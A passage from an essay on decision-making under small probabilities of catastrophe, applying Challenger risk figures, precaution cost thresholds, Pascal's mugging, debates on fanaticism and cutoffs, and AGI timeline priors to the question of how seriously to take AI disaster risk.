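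The shuttle flew 133 successful missions and two fatal ones before it retired in 2011. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, as the engineers estimated, the probability of exactly two losses in 135 flights would have been about 24 per cent. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. The record is therefore roughly 260,000 times as likely on the engineers' figure as on the managers'. Before Challenger, however, the record slightly favoured the managers' figure, because 24 flights without a loss were 1.3 times as likely on it as on the engineers'. NASA officials took past successes as evidence that damaged seals were safe, and Feynman compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

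Even the engineers were probably too optimistic. A press report copied on the website collectSPACE says that a later NASA analysis put the risk at about 1 in 10 for the flights leading up to Challenger. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk had hardly fallen over the first 25 flights. A run of safe flights had not made the shuttle safer, because nobody had dealt with the main sources of danger.

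### The aviation benchmark and the burden of proof

Seven people died on Challenger, and a disaster with advanced AI might kill eight billion. Price therefore suggests a stricter standard than NASA's, that of commercial aviation. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, so three serious accidents a year would be a rate of about one in 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that threatens the species.

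A rate per flight is hard to apply to AI, though, because nobody has said what corresponds to a flight. It might be one new system, a year of research, or the whole project. Nobody could show that a new technology meets the standard, either. Feynman noted that confirming a failure rate as low as 1 in 100,000 would take an inordinate number of tests, and airlines know their rate only because they have made so many flights. One in 10 million may be a sensible goal, but if AI had to be shown to meet it before anyone could stop worrying, even a safe AI would fail.

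Price also argues that the burden of proof falls more heavily on people who want to set aside a possible danger of extinction, because wrongly setting aside a real danger would do far more harm than wrongly taking an imaginary one seriously. He concedes that there are major figures on both sides, but thinks we should be sceptical of experts who are overly dismissive and ask whether they have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong.

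His question is fair, but it risks counting the stakes twice. Suppose that ten experts put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent and ten equally good ones put it at 0.1 per cent. A simple average gives about 5 per cent, and anyone worried about extinction can then apply a low bar to that figure. If they also give the second group less weight because so much is at stake, they let the stakes affect the probability as well as the bar, which Hempel's limit rules out. There may be other reasons to discount a dismissive expert, such as carelessness or a financial interest, but these apply to alarmed experts too.

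Price considers the objection that the shuttle engineers had objective probabilities and that nobody has them for AI. He calls this a difference of degree, since there had been no large statistical trials of the shuttle, and people who manage risks often have to rely on rough and contested judgements. He's right that they can't avoid this when doing nothing is also a choice. But the difference is very large. NASA's range safety officer could look up nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed. Feynman thought that about 1 in 50 was a reasonable figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. AI forecasters have no comparable record of earlier superintelligences to base an estimate on.

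Price also knows that a low enough bar could prohibit almost anything, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. His main reply is that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. If so, his principle matters less than it first appears to. A 10 per cent chance of extinction would worry almost anyone even without the principle, so the estimate needs defending more than the principle does.

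### When a precaution is worth its cost

Price's principle concerns which dangers we may ignore, but people spend money on measures, and a terrible danger does not guarantee that any particular measure will help. Suppose that a loss L has a probability p, and that a measure costing C removes a fraction r of that probability. The measure lowers the probability from p to p(1 − r), so it saves rpL on average. It pays for itself when rpL is greater than C, that is, when

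p > C/(rL)

The homeowner's threshold of a third for strengthening her house comes from this formula, with r equal to 1.

Now suppose that a programme of AI safety research costs $100 million and that a disaster would cost $100 trillion, which is roughly what the world economy produces in a year. These figures are illustrative, and a price for human extinction would presumably be higher. The threshold depends on what the research achieves:

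| Fraction of the risk that the research removes (r) | Research pays if the probability of disaster is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 10% |
| 0.0001% | 100%, so it never pays |

The following cases all assume the same enormous loss. If the research removes 1 per cent of the risk, a one in 10,000 chance of disaster is enough to justify it. If it removes 0.001 per cent, the chance must exceed one in ten. If it removes 0.0001 per cent, it would break even only if disaster were certain.

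An argument that moves from "the stakes are vast" and "the probability isn't zero" to "we should fund this programme" therefore lacks a premise about how much the programme would reduce the risk. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent must also believe that the programme removes at least one ten-thousandth of that chance. That may well be true, but a growth curve for computing power is no evidence for it. Better evidence would be a method that makes present systems easier to control, with some reason to expect it to work on much stronger ones. A programme could also add to the risk, if its safety research made AI systems more useful and so hastened the arrival of dangerous ones, or if its warnings encouraged governments to race. The fraction would then be negative, and a larger L would be a stronger reason not to fund the programme.

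The engineers at Thiokol knew they could deal with the cold by waiting for a warmer day. Suppose, again using invented figures, that waiting would have cost $5 million and removed half of the risk of a $5 billion loss. Waiting then pays if the risk is above 1 in 500. The engineers' general figure of 1 in 100 is well above this threshold and the managers' figure is far below it, so the decision to fly depends on which estimate one accepts. Challenger is persuasive largely because the remedy was cheap and obvious, and nobody has an equally obvious remedy for a superintelligence that might not arrive.

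### Müller's plane and the doubtful sceptic

The philosopher Vincent Müller gives a simpler argument for paying attention to unlikely disasters in *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A 3 per cent chance that a plane will crash is reason enough not to board it. He argues that if superintelligence carries a similar chance of human extinction, that is entirely sufficient to motivate research into the danger.

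A 3 per cent chance of a plane crash is a small probability that nobody would ignore. If missing the flight costs a passenger $1,000 and she values her life at $10 million, she should get off whenever the chance of a crash is above 0.01 per cent, and 3 per cent is 300 times that. But her r is 1, because leaving the plane removes all of her risk from that flight. Research on AI is more like paying engineers to study metal fatigue while the plane is in the air, which could easily be worth the money but depends on whether they find something in time. Müller claims only that the research is worth doing, and the comparison supports that modest claim fairly well.

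The 3 per cent is an assumption that a convinced sceptic won't grant. Müller has another argument for such sceptics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. He argues that even if they find the case against a singularity compelling, there is still a significant possibility that they are wrong, because philosophy has no secure method for settling such questions, and perhaps AI research doesn't either. He concludes that even people who think a singularity very improbable have some justification for discussing such a high-impact risk.

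The argument works better if we separate the sceptic's two doubts. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure of a proof that no machine can far surpass humans. A sound proof would rule out a singularity, but she thinks the chance would be 10 per cent if the proof is flawed. The overall probability she gives a singularity should then be 0.05 × 10 per cent, or 0.5 per cent. If she also thinks that 30 per cent of singularities would be disastrous, she should give a disastrous one a probability of 0.15 per cent. At that probability, the research in the table is worth its cost if it removes 1 per cent of the risk, but not if it removes only 0.001 per cent.

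The conclusion depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure. A flaw in a proof that something is impossible does not make the thing likely. Someone could be wrong about why Thorstad's dictator will never come to power and still be right that she won't. Müller's argument is strongest against a sceptic who would find a singularity quite plausible if not for a single clever argument, and weak against someone who sees no good reason to expect one. The same humility should also lower the credence of people who are sure that a singularity is coming.

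### Attention and action

A risk can be likely enough to deserve attention without being likely enough to justify action. Price moves rather easily between the two, writing both of "taking a risk seriously" and of what level of risk we should accept. The formula gives them different thresholds because the cost, C, differs so much between measures. If a worldwide halt to advanced AI cost $10 trillion and removed half of the risk of a $100 trillion loss, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of disaster were above 20 per cent. A sceptic who puts that chance at 0.15 per cent could consistently support the research and oppose the halt, and neither position would show what she believes about AI.

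Emergency room doctors accept many false alarms about heart attacks because the first tests, an electrocardiogram and a blood test, are cheap and soon show who needs further care. They don't operate on everyone with chest pain. Research on a singularity may also cost relatively little, but it's less clear that it leads to an answer.

### The price of a false alarm

False alarms can also do harm. Douglas mentions the burden of needless regulation when scientists overstate a chemical's danger. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the study of existential risk itself poses a high "response risk", roughly the danger that responses to a threat cause harm. They blame, among other things, simplistic models of threats and a reliance on expected value. For example, a government that feared a runaway machine might take sweeping powers over research and keep them after the fear had passed.

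Even justified warnings about unlikely disasters will usually look like false alarms. If people act on every danger with a probability of one in 10,000, then in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 the disaster would not have happened anyway. Each action may have been justified, but the public will see a long series of disasters that didn't happen and may stop listening. Emergency room doctors can check their standard of evidence against what happens to their patients, but someone who warns of a singularity can always say "not yet", so the warning may never count as a mistake and nobody learns whether the standard was too low.

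According to Jones, a risk analysis gave NASA's Apollo programme less than a 5 per cent chance of success. Apollo reached the Moon on time and lost nobody in space, although three astronauts had died in a fire on the ground. The estimate may have been far too pessimistic, but Jones thinks awareness of the risk led to an intense effort to make the missions safe, in which case the pessimism was useful. However, NASA's administrator feared that such numbers would do irreparable harm and stopped the analysis. Because the warning had looked false, people were less willing to listen to a true one later. NASA designed the shuttle without risk analysis, which Jones considers the fundamental cause of the Challenger disaster.

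Many dangers also pass a low bar. Engineered diseases, nuclear war and asteroids all threaten enormous losses, so a fund that can afford only one programme has to compare the expected saving per dollar, rpL/C, for each. A speculative danger can rank first, but showing that it does requires an estimate of r as well as a large L.

### Benefits that never arrive

The thresholds so far leave out what people might lose by being careful. Müller expects the outcome of superintelligence to be extreme, either extremely bad or extremely good for humanity. Anyone who counts a small chance of extinction should therefore also count a small chance that advanced AI would cure most diseases. Suppose that this benefit is worth B and has a probability q, and that the measure removes a fraction s of that probability. The measure now pays only when

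rpL > C + sqB

Suppose a measure costs $100 million and removes 1 per cent of a 0.5 per cent chance of losing $100 trillion. It saves $5 billion on average, or fifty times its cost. But if it also removes 0.1 per cent of a 10 per cent chance of gaining $100 trillion, it gives up $10 billion on average, and the world is better off without it. Larger stakes don't strengthen the case for the measure if the potential gain grows with the potential loss. Anyone who demands established evidence for the benefits but accepts speculation about the harms, or the reverse, will miss this tradeoff.

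How much the objection matters depends on the measure. Research that makes AI easier to control might increase the chance of the benefits, in which case s is negative and the objection becomes a reason to do the research. A permanent ban would give up nearly all the benefits. A delay falls in between, because a cure that arrives ten years late is still worth having. Extinction, unlike a delay, is irreversible, which favours caution when a short delay would remove much of the risk, although the cure would come too late for everyone who died of the disease in those ten years.

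## Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

A precaution is worth taking when the probability of disaster is above C/(rL), so a large enough loss L can bring the threshold below any nonzero probability. Large enough gains have the same effect. Suppose a fund can either save 1,000 people for certain or finance a project with a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving 10^16 people, most of them not yet born. The expected value of the project is a million lives (10^16 divided by 10^10), a thousand times that of the certain rescue. Anyone who maximises expected value must choose the project, even though it will almost certainly fail and the 1,000 people will die.

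People often defend expected value as a policy that works in the long run. The fund would need to back about 7 billion such projects for an even chance of one success, giving up 7 trillion lives it could have saved for certain, about sixty times as many people as have ever been born. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that we live only once and make too few decisions for such gambles to average out. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, finds this plausible for choices about one's own life but less so in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on decisions by countless people, whose gambles may average out even if one person's don't. But humanity doesn't have the billions of independent ways to save 10^16 people that this would require.

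### From the wager to the mugging

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal gave the classic argument of this kind in his *Pensées*, published in 1670 after his death:

1. God exists or does not, and reason cannot settle which.
2. Everyone has to bet, because living without belief is already a bet.
3. A believer stands to gain infinite happiness and risks only something finite.
4. Any positive probability of an infinite gain is worth more than any finite stake, so one should bet on God.

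Denis Diderot remarked in the following century that an imam could reason the same way. There might also be a god who rewards honest doubters and punishes people who believe only for the reward. If each of these gods has some positive probability, every way of life has infinite expected value, so expected value gives no reason to prefer one over another. This holds even if one god is twice as probable as another, because half of infinity is still infinite. If the rewards were finite, the probabilities would matter, but the bettor would then need evidence about which god is more likely, and the wager was supposed to work without such evidence.

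In 2007 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, that posed a version of Pascal's wager with finite stakes. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill an unimaginably large but finite number of people. The threat is hard to believe, but Yudkowsky's concern was with formal methods of reasoning that give simpler hypotheses a higher starting probability. Because a short phrase can name a gigantic number, under these methods the number of victims can grow far faster than the probability of the threat falls. In 2009 Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue in the journal *Analysis*. An unarmed mugger promises Pascal a reward tomorrow in return for his wallet today. However unlikely Pascal thinks it is that the mugger will keep his word, the mugger can name a reward large enough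 to make the bargain worthwhile, and Pascal eventually hands over the wallet.

Diderot's objection applies here too. The stranger might hurt people only if he is paid, or some other stranger might reward those who refuse. Paying is then better only if the stranger's story is slightly more probable than its opposite. With 10^16 lives at stake, a difference of one in 10 trillion between the two probabilities changes the expected value by a thousand lives. Nobody can estimate the probabilities that precisely, so the sign of the expected value is as uncertain as it was for Good's ultraintelligent machine. This is a good practical reason to keep the five dollars, but it doesn't show what to do when the evidence does favour one side by a tiny margin.

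### The devil's 50,000 offers

It is hard to find a general rule that permits refusing to pay. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person whom God grants one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange that certain year for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years. He then keeps offering exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night. The probability would fall to the fund's 1 in 10 billion after only about 23,000 exchanges.

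Any general theory of such choices has to accept at least one of these:

- **Recklessness.** The last ticket really is better than the first, and a tiny chance of a vast enough good beats any good that is certain. Wilkinson calls nearly the same view fanaticism.
- **Timidity.** At some point the devil's offer is no improvement, because no increase in the reward, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
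- **Non-transitivity.** Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

Most people who would refuse the mugger are presumably timid, and Beckstead and Thomas try to show that timidity has implausible consequences. Suppose a raffle gives a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. A new version saves 10,000 if the ticket wins, except that one winning draw in a hundred goes wrong and saves only 999. That is surely better. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 when it goes wrong. After a thousand such changes, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, this final raffle is better than the original. A timid theory has to deny that conclusion for some choice of numbers, which means rejecting a change that puts one life at a small risk for a much larger chance of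 saving ten times as many people.

Timid views usually put a ceiling on value, so that once things are good enough, making them better counts for almost nothing. Oddly, this means that if wonderful things had happened in distant galaxies long ago, the world might already be close to the ceiling, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would then matter very little. A ceiling on harms is even less convincing, because an extra year of misery doesn't seem to matter less when there has already been a great deal of it.

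Recklessness has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories also rank any chance of an infinite reward above every finite certainty, which brings back Pascal's original wager and its problem of rival gods. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, one defender of fanaticism accepts the wager where morality is concerned.

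### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson agrees that fanaticism is counterintuitive, but doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are very reliable. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as when the rate was 1 in a million. In another study, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. These are clear mistakes, but 1 per cent is a hundred million times the fund's 1 in 10 billion, so people who are wrong to ignore a 1 per cent chance might still be right to ignore the fund's.

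Wilkinson's main case consists of four arguments, none of which assumes that we should maximise expected value. The first resembles the devil's offers. If a much larger reward can always make up for a slightly lower chance of success, and betterness is transitive, then fanaticism follows. Wilkinson admits that a critic might give up the first premise without much regret, and thinks the later arguments are harder to reject.

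The second starts by supposing that fanaticism is false. Then there is some certain good, say saving 1,000 people, that beats a one in a billion chance of saving any number at all. Now consider a smaller certain good, such as saving one person. There are two possibilities:

1. The long shot can beat the smaller good. In that case, take a long shot that does, and multiply the number saved by a thousand in both options. The probabilities and proportions are unchanged, but the ranking has changed, since no long shot at those odds beats saving 1,000 for certain. This breaks a principle that Wilkinson calls Scale Independence.
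2. The long shot can't beat any certain good, however small. Then, somewhere between one in a billion and certainty, there must be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that the higher chance of almost nothing is at least as good as the lower chance of an astronomical benefit. The ranking is absurdly sensitive to a difference that nobody could measure.

Bottomley and Williamson continued the debate in *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024), published in the journal *Ethics*. A critic can reasonably doubt one premise, Scale Independence. Somebody might prefer a 90 per cent chance of saving two people to saving one for certain, but refuse a 90 per cent chance of saving eight billion when they could save four billion for certain, because failure would now mean the end of everyone. Each life is worth the same in both cases, as Wilkinson would reply, but that doesn't settle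 how much risk of total failure a person may accept, and people who become more cautious as the stakes rise don't seem obviously irrational.

The third argument is that if value has a ceiling, how well the ancient Egyptians lived affects which charity we should support today, because happier Egyptians would leave less room below the ceiling. Their lives shouldn't affect our choice, since nothing we do now can change them. With a ceiling, the fund might have to research living conditions in ancient Egypt before choosing its projects.

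The fourth argument, Wilkinson's own, is about uncertainty over events in the ancient Indus Valley. It relies on a modest rule called stochastic dominance, which says that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of total value and more likely to reach some. Saving 1,000 people for certain helps the world to reach a given total only if everything else falls short by less than 1,000 lives. If we are uncertain enough about how well life went in the Indus Valley, the chance of falling within that narrow gap is tiny. A long shot at an enormous benefit rarely succeeds, but when it does, it closes a much wider gap. With the right kind of uncertainty, the long shot is better at every level, so even someone who rejects fanaticism has to prefer it. But she also knows that if archaeologists told her exactly what had happened, she would no longer prefer the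 long shot, whatever they had found. Wilkinson thinks it deeply irrational to hold a judgement while knowing that you would drop it if you learned more.

He also reports the philosopher Christian Tarsney's argument that we already have roughly the right kind of uncertainty, because we don't know how many inhabited planets there are. Tarsney thinks this often makes a long shot better than a sure thing, even when the long shot's probability is one in a billion, and probably when it is much lower. If Tarsney is right, someone could reject fanaticism and still have to make many of the choices that seemed fanatical.

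### Replies to the defence

The principle behind the Indus Valley argument also counts against fanatics. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, uses gambles like the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins a prize that doubles with every toss. Every prize is finite, but the expected prize is infinite. A fanatic must accept that there can be gambles worth more than any prize they could pay. Suppose she is offered tickets for two separate games of this kind, and the second pays slightly more for every result. She should prefer the second ticket. But whatever prize she then learns it will pay, that prize is finite, so she should prefer the unplayed first ticket. The fanatic, too, therefore holds a judgement that she knows she would drop on learning more.

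Russell finds a similar problem with the principle that unaffected events in distant places can't matter. If only the number of happy lives counts, this principle contradicts stochastic dominance when applied to every gamble, including those with infinitely many possible results. Versions of both principles that exclude the infinite cases do support fanaticism when combined with some further assumptions. That helps only if there is a good reason to trust these narrower versions once the general ones have failed. Russell doubts that there is, though he says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, maintains that the premises of the Egyptology argument can still be defended.

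These replies remove much of the pressure to accept fanaticism, since its supporters also have an embarrassing consequence to explain, but they don't show that the fund should save the thousand. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) suggests that people who find fanaticism counterintuitive should adopt an intermediate view, on which a person's preferences may be incomplete. The fund could then reasonably save the thousand without saying that the long shot is worse. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* goes further and favours a moderate theory that denies the long shot is better. Either view would let someone refuse the mugger, but a government with a limited budget could not use either to decide where to stop on a list of possible disasters.

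### Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff

A cutoff seems to offer that. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, and Monton, who defends the idea, calls it Nicolausian discounting. Proposed cutoffs vary widely. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day, while Monton's figure is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The fund's 1 in 10 billion chance is small enough to ignore under Buffon's cutoff but not under Monton's.

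A worse difficulty is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. Suppose that the cutoff is one in a million and a new technology has a five in a million chance of killing everyone, so the danger counts. If an analyst instead lists ten different ways in which the technology could kill everyone, each with a chance of one in two million, every item falls below the cutoff, even though the total risk is the same. Beckstead and Thomas give a more extreme example. If someone will receive a randomly chosen length of extra life between zero and one year, each exact length has a probability of zero, so the rule would ignore every possible result.

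They describe a repair called tail discounting. The analyst ranks outcomes from worst to best, rather than examining them one at a time, and ignores only the extreme ends of the ranking, except to break ties. With a cutoff of one in a million, the analyst ignores the worst outcomes up to a combined probability of one in a million. The ten routes to extinction have a combined probability of five in a million, so the danger counts however many routes the analyst lists. But tail discounting is still timid. A disaster with a chance of 1.1 in a million can outweigh enormous losses, while one with a chance of 0.9 in a million counts only as a tie-breaker, even if it would be a trillion times worse.

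A defender of cutoffs might say that nobody can distinguish very small probabilities from zero, so a decision rule has to allow some margin of error. Wilkinson replies that a rule with a cutoff needs a margin too. If it is permissible to ignore probabilities just below the cutoff, it should also be permissible to ignore those slightly above it, and repeating this step would let us ignore everything. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the cutoff marks a real difference in how much outcomes matter. It seems unfair as a criticism of cutoffs used as rough guides, since a speed limit is useful even though 71 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than 70.

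### Smaller credence for larger promises

Another way to resist the mugger is to argue that his promise becomes less likely to be true as he raises the offer, because a liar can promise a large reward as easily as a small one, but few people could deliver it. If the probability falls in proportion to the size of the promise, raising the offer doesn't increase its expected value. Suppose we give a promise to save 1,000 people a probability of one in a billion. A promise to save 10^16 people is ten trillion times larger, so it gets a probability of one in 10^22. Each promise then has an expected value of one millionth of a life.

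In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, the economist Robin Hanson gave a reason for a penalty of this size. If one person can decide the fate of 10^16 others, very few people can be in that position, so each person should start out thinking she is very unlikely to be one of them. The same reasoning applies to anyone who thinks her own work on AI will determine whether an immense future comes about.

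Yudkowsky later objected that such a penalty can make a person impossible to persuade. By Bayes' theorem, someone who starts at one in 10^22 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10^22 to reach an even chance. Even if the sky opened and the mugger demonstrated his powers, she would be more likely to conclude that she was hallucinating. That may be the right conclusion in a single strange encounter, but it would be a bad rule for scientists, who would have to reject good evidence of an unusual opportunity just because so many lives depended on it. The penalty is more reasonable as a starting point that ordinary evidence can overcome, but it would then sometimes be too small to offset the stakes, and the mugger's argument would work again in those cases.

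Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a more practical argument in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). It concerned donors who calculate how much good each charity does from a chain of guesses, then give to the one with the highest figure. Karnofsky treats the figure as an uncertain measurement, which a Bayesian should combine with what she already believed about how much good charities usually do. The rougher the estimate, the less weight she should give it.

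Suppose her prior is a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, in some unit of good done per dollar. If she then sees an estimate of x, and its error has a standard deviation of s, she should expect x/(1 + s²). For example, if the estimate is 10 and s is 1, she should expect 5. Very speculative estimates tend to have errors about as large as themselves. If s equals x, a larger estimate gives her less reason to donate once it is above 1, because she should expect 0.5 from an estimate of 1, about 0.1 from an estimate of 10, and about 0.001 from an estimate of 1,000.

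The result depends on the bell curve, which makes charities a thousand times better than usual practically impossible before anyone has looked at the evidence. If a few charities really are that good, the prior should have a longer tail, and a large estimate should keep more of its size. Karnofsky's argument also discounts an estimate less when the evidence is better, because a more reliable estimate has a smaller s. He criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012 and advised against donating to it, but by 2016 he had changed his mind about the importance of risks from advanced AI. This was consistent with his argument, which required him to discount rough calculations about those risks but not to treat the risks as negligible.

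### Whether singularity forecasts are Pascalian

Critics often compare worry about a singularity to Pascal's wager, because both involve immense stakes and something nobody has observed. In 2009, Yudkowsky called this comparison the "Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy". He argued that Pascal's reasoning fails because the probability is tiny and equally improbable gods offer the opposite rewards, not because the prize is large. Someone who dismisses a forecast merely because the stakes are high is treating them as evidence of a low probability, which is no better than treating them as evidence of a high one. Price answers the charge of Pascal's mugging in much the same way.

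This is right about the forecast itself. A 5 per cent chance of a disastrous singularity would be no more Pascalian than the homeowner's 5 per cent chance that her house was sinking. The forecast becomes Pascalian only if its probability is tiny and the case for taking it seriously rests entirely on the size of the stakes.

But a sceptic can accept the 5 per cent and still point out that the probability relevant to a donor is that her own money prevents the catastrophe. Russell quotes Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one part in 10^24 would be better than saving 100,000 people directly. Choosing so small a reduction in risk over saving those people would be a Pascalian gamble even if the catastrophe itself were likely.

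Suppose, again with invented figures, that the world will spend $10 billion on AI safety and that a donor has $5,000, which is one part in two million of the total. Assume that the benefits of the research are proportional to the spending. The chance that her donation prevents a disaster then depends on how much of the 5 per cent risk the whole programme removes:

| Share of the risk removed by the whole programme | Chance that the donation prevents disaster | Expected lives saved, counting 8 billion people | Expected lives saved, counting 10^16 people |
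|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 400 million | 20 | 25 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 40 billion | 0.2 | 250,000 |
| One part in 100 million | 1 in 4 quadrillion | 0.000002 | 2.5 |

Wilkinson cites a 2019 GiveWell estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation prevented the death of one young child for about every $3,710 donated, so the donor could instead expect to save 1.3 lives. Counting only people alive today, she should prefer the research if it removes a tenth of the risk but bednets if it removes a thousandth, so evidence about how well the research works could change her mind. Once she counts 10^16 people, she should expect the research to save more lives in every row, including the last, where it has almost no effect. An argument that depends on the final column is Pascalian in the important sense that hardly any finding about the research could defeat it.

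Even in the first row, the donor has only a 1 in 400 million chance of making a difference. Voters accept similar odds. Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated that an American voter had on average about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, and few people call voting fanatical. If two million donors gave $5,000 each, they would pay for the entire programme and together reduce the risk by half a percentage point. Under Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000, each donor should ignore her own contribution, even though the group's combined contribution is fifty times the cutoff. This is the partition problem applied to people instead of outcomes. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, discounting small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging but does not defeat the case for concern about the far future.

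The comparison with voting has a weakness. Everyone knows how votes add up, and somebody is certain to win the election. Safety research might fail completely, or it might depend on one discovery that money can't hurry. In either case, a small chance for each donor doesn't add up to a sizeable chance for the group. A donor who believes the programme has a real prospect of success is in much the same position as a voter. But if she has no estimate of that prospect and gives only because the future could contain 10^16 people, she is in the same position as Bostrom's Pascal when he hands over his wallet.

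## Where the probabilities come from and how far to trust them

A donor comparing AI safety research with bednets needs to estimate how likely a disaster is. Since no singularity has happened before, forecasters have to estimate its probability by comparing it with other upheavals, accounting for the decades in which AI researchers have fallen short of their goals, multiplying the probabilities of several premises, or asking experts.

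### Choosing which past to compare with

A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone estimates the probability of a new one. The economist Robin Hanson chose the occasions on which human economic growth changed speed. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he divides human history into three eras of roughly steady growth, measuring the hunting era by population:

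| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 so far |

If growth speeds up again by 60 to 250 times, the world economy will go from doubling every 15 years to doubling every three weeks to three months. (Hanson gives a week to a month, which would fit a present doubling time of about six years, the figure in one of his earlier models.) If each era lasts a similar number of doublings, the next change was overdue in 2008. But Hanson also counts the growth of animal brains before humans as an era, and it lasted 16 doublings. Based on that era, he expects the next change by around 2075.

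The forecast also depends on which curve one fits. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted two curves to the same record about equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 per cent. The first adds up separate growth processes and implies a next doubling time of anywhere from about 18 days to four years. The second lets the old and new economies help or compete with each other and implies 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

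Hanson acknowledges that he has little evidence. He thinks it would be foolish to expect with confidence that the patterns will continue, but also foolish to ignore them. As he explains in his blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, one has to assume that the number of doublings, the sharpness of the change and the size of the speed-up will all resemble those of the last few eras. Even steady exponential growth within the present era is in dispute. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find in *Is Growth Additive?* that productivity rises by steps of similar size rather than by a constant percentage. Productivity is only one source of growth in output, so this doesn't refute Hanson, but it makes his starting assumption less certain.

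A worse problem is that nothing in the historical record shows which reference class a singularity belongs to. A singularity seems likely within a century or so if it is classed with jumps in economic growth, but close to impossible if it is classed with predicted ends of the world, since every such prediction that has come due has failed. Both classes fit, so the estimate depends largely on which one the forecaster chooses.

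### Allowing for decades of failure

In 2021 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, published a forecast by its analyst Tom Davidson that uses several reference classes. Davidson estimated when someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. If a singularity requires AGI, its probability can't be higher than his figures.

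"Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines" begins with a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. When N attempts have all failed, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(N + 2) chance of success. AI research began in 1956, so if each year is an attempt, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, and the chance of success in 2021 was 1 in 66. The chance of success at some point from 2021 to 2036 was 20 per cent. But by the same rule, the founders of the field had a 50 per cent chance of success in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten, which is absurdly high for such an ambitious project.

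Davidson therefore replaces the 2 with a larger number, m, that reflects how hard the task seemed before anyone tried it. The chance of success in the first year is then 1/m, and the chance of success within the next k years is k/(N + m + k − 1):

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance within the first ten years | Chance by 2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91% | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 9% |
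| 1 in 300 | 3% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1.5% |

Past failure should greatly lower the estimates only of people who expected quick success. Someone who began at 1 in 2 should now be at 1 in 66, but someone who began at 1 in 300 should still be at 1 in 364. Researchers' lack of success since the 1950s therefore can't justify a very low probability by itself. A sceptic must also have thought the task extremely hard to begin with, or have other evidence.

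Davidson chooses m by looking at past technologies. He gives most weight to the ambitious goals of well-funded scientific fields, and thinks AGI deserved at least a 5 per cent chance in its first 50 years, which makes m no more than about 1,000. He also gives some weight to technological changes that transformed work and society, and counts two, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Two in 10,000 years gives an average annual chance of 1 in 5,000. But Davidson assumes that such changes are more likely when technology is advancing quickly, which raises the annual chance in 1957 to between 1 in 130 and 1 in 40, about 40 to 125 times the average.

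Davidson uses an m of about 300, then allows for rapid growth in the number of AI researchers and in computing power by counting more attempts in each year. His final estimates are 8 per cent by 2036 (range 1 to 18) and 20 per cent by 2100 (range 5 to 35). He calls the judgements behind them highly subjective. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, calls the method useless because research has no clear "first trial" to assign a probability to. Davidson found that models in which researchers have to complete several steps gave similar results after a few decades, so treating research as a series of identical attempts may have little effect on the estimates.

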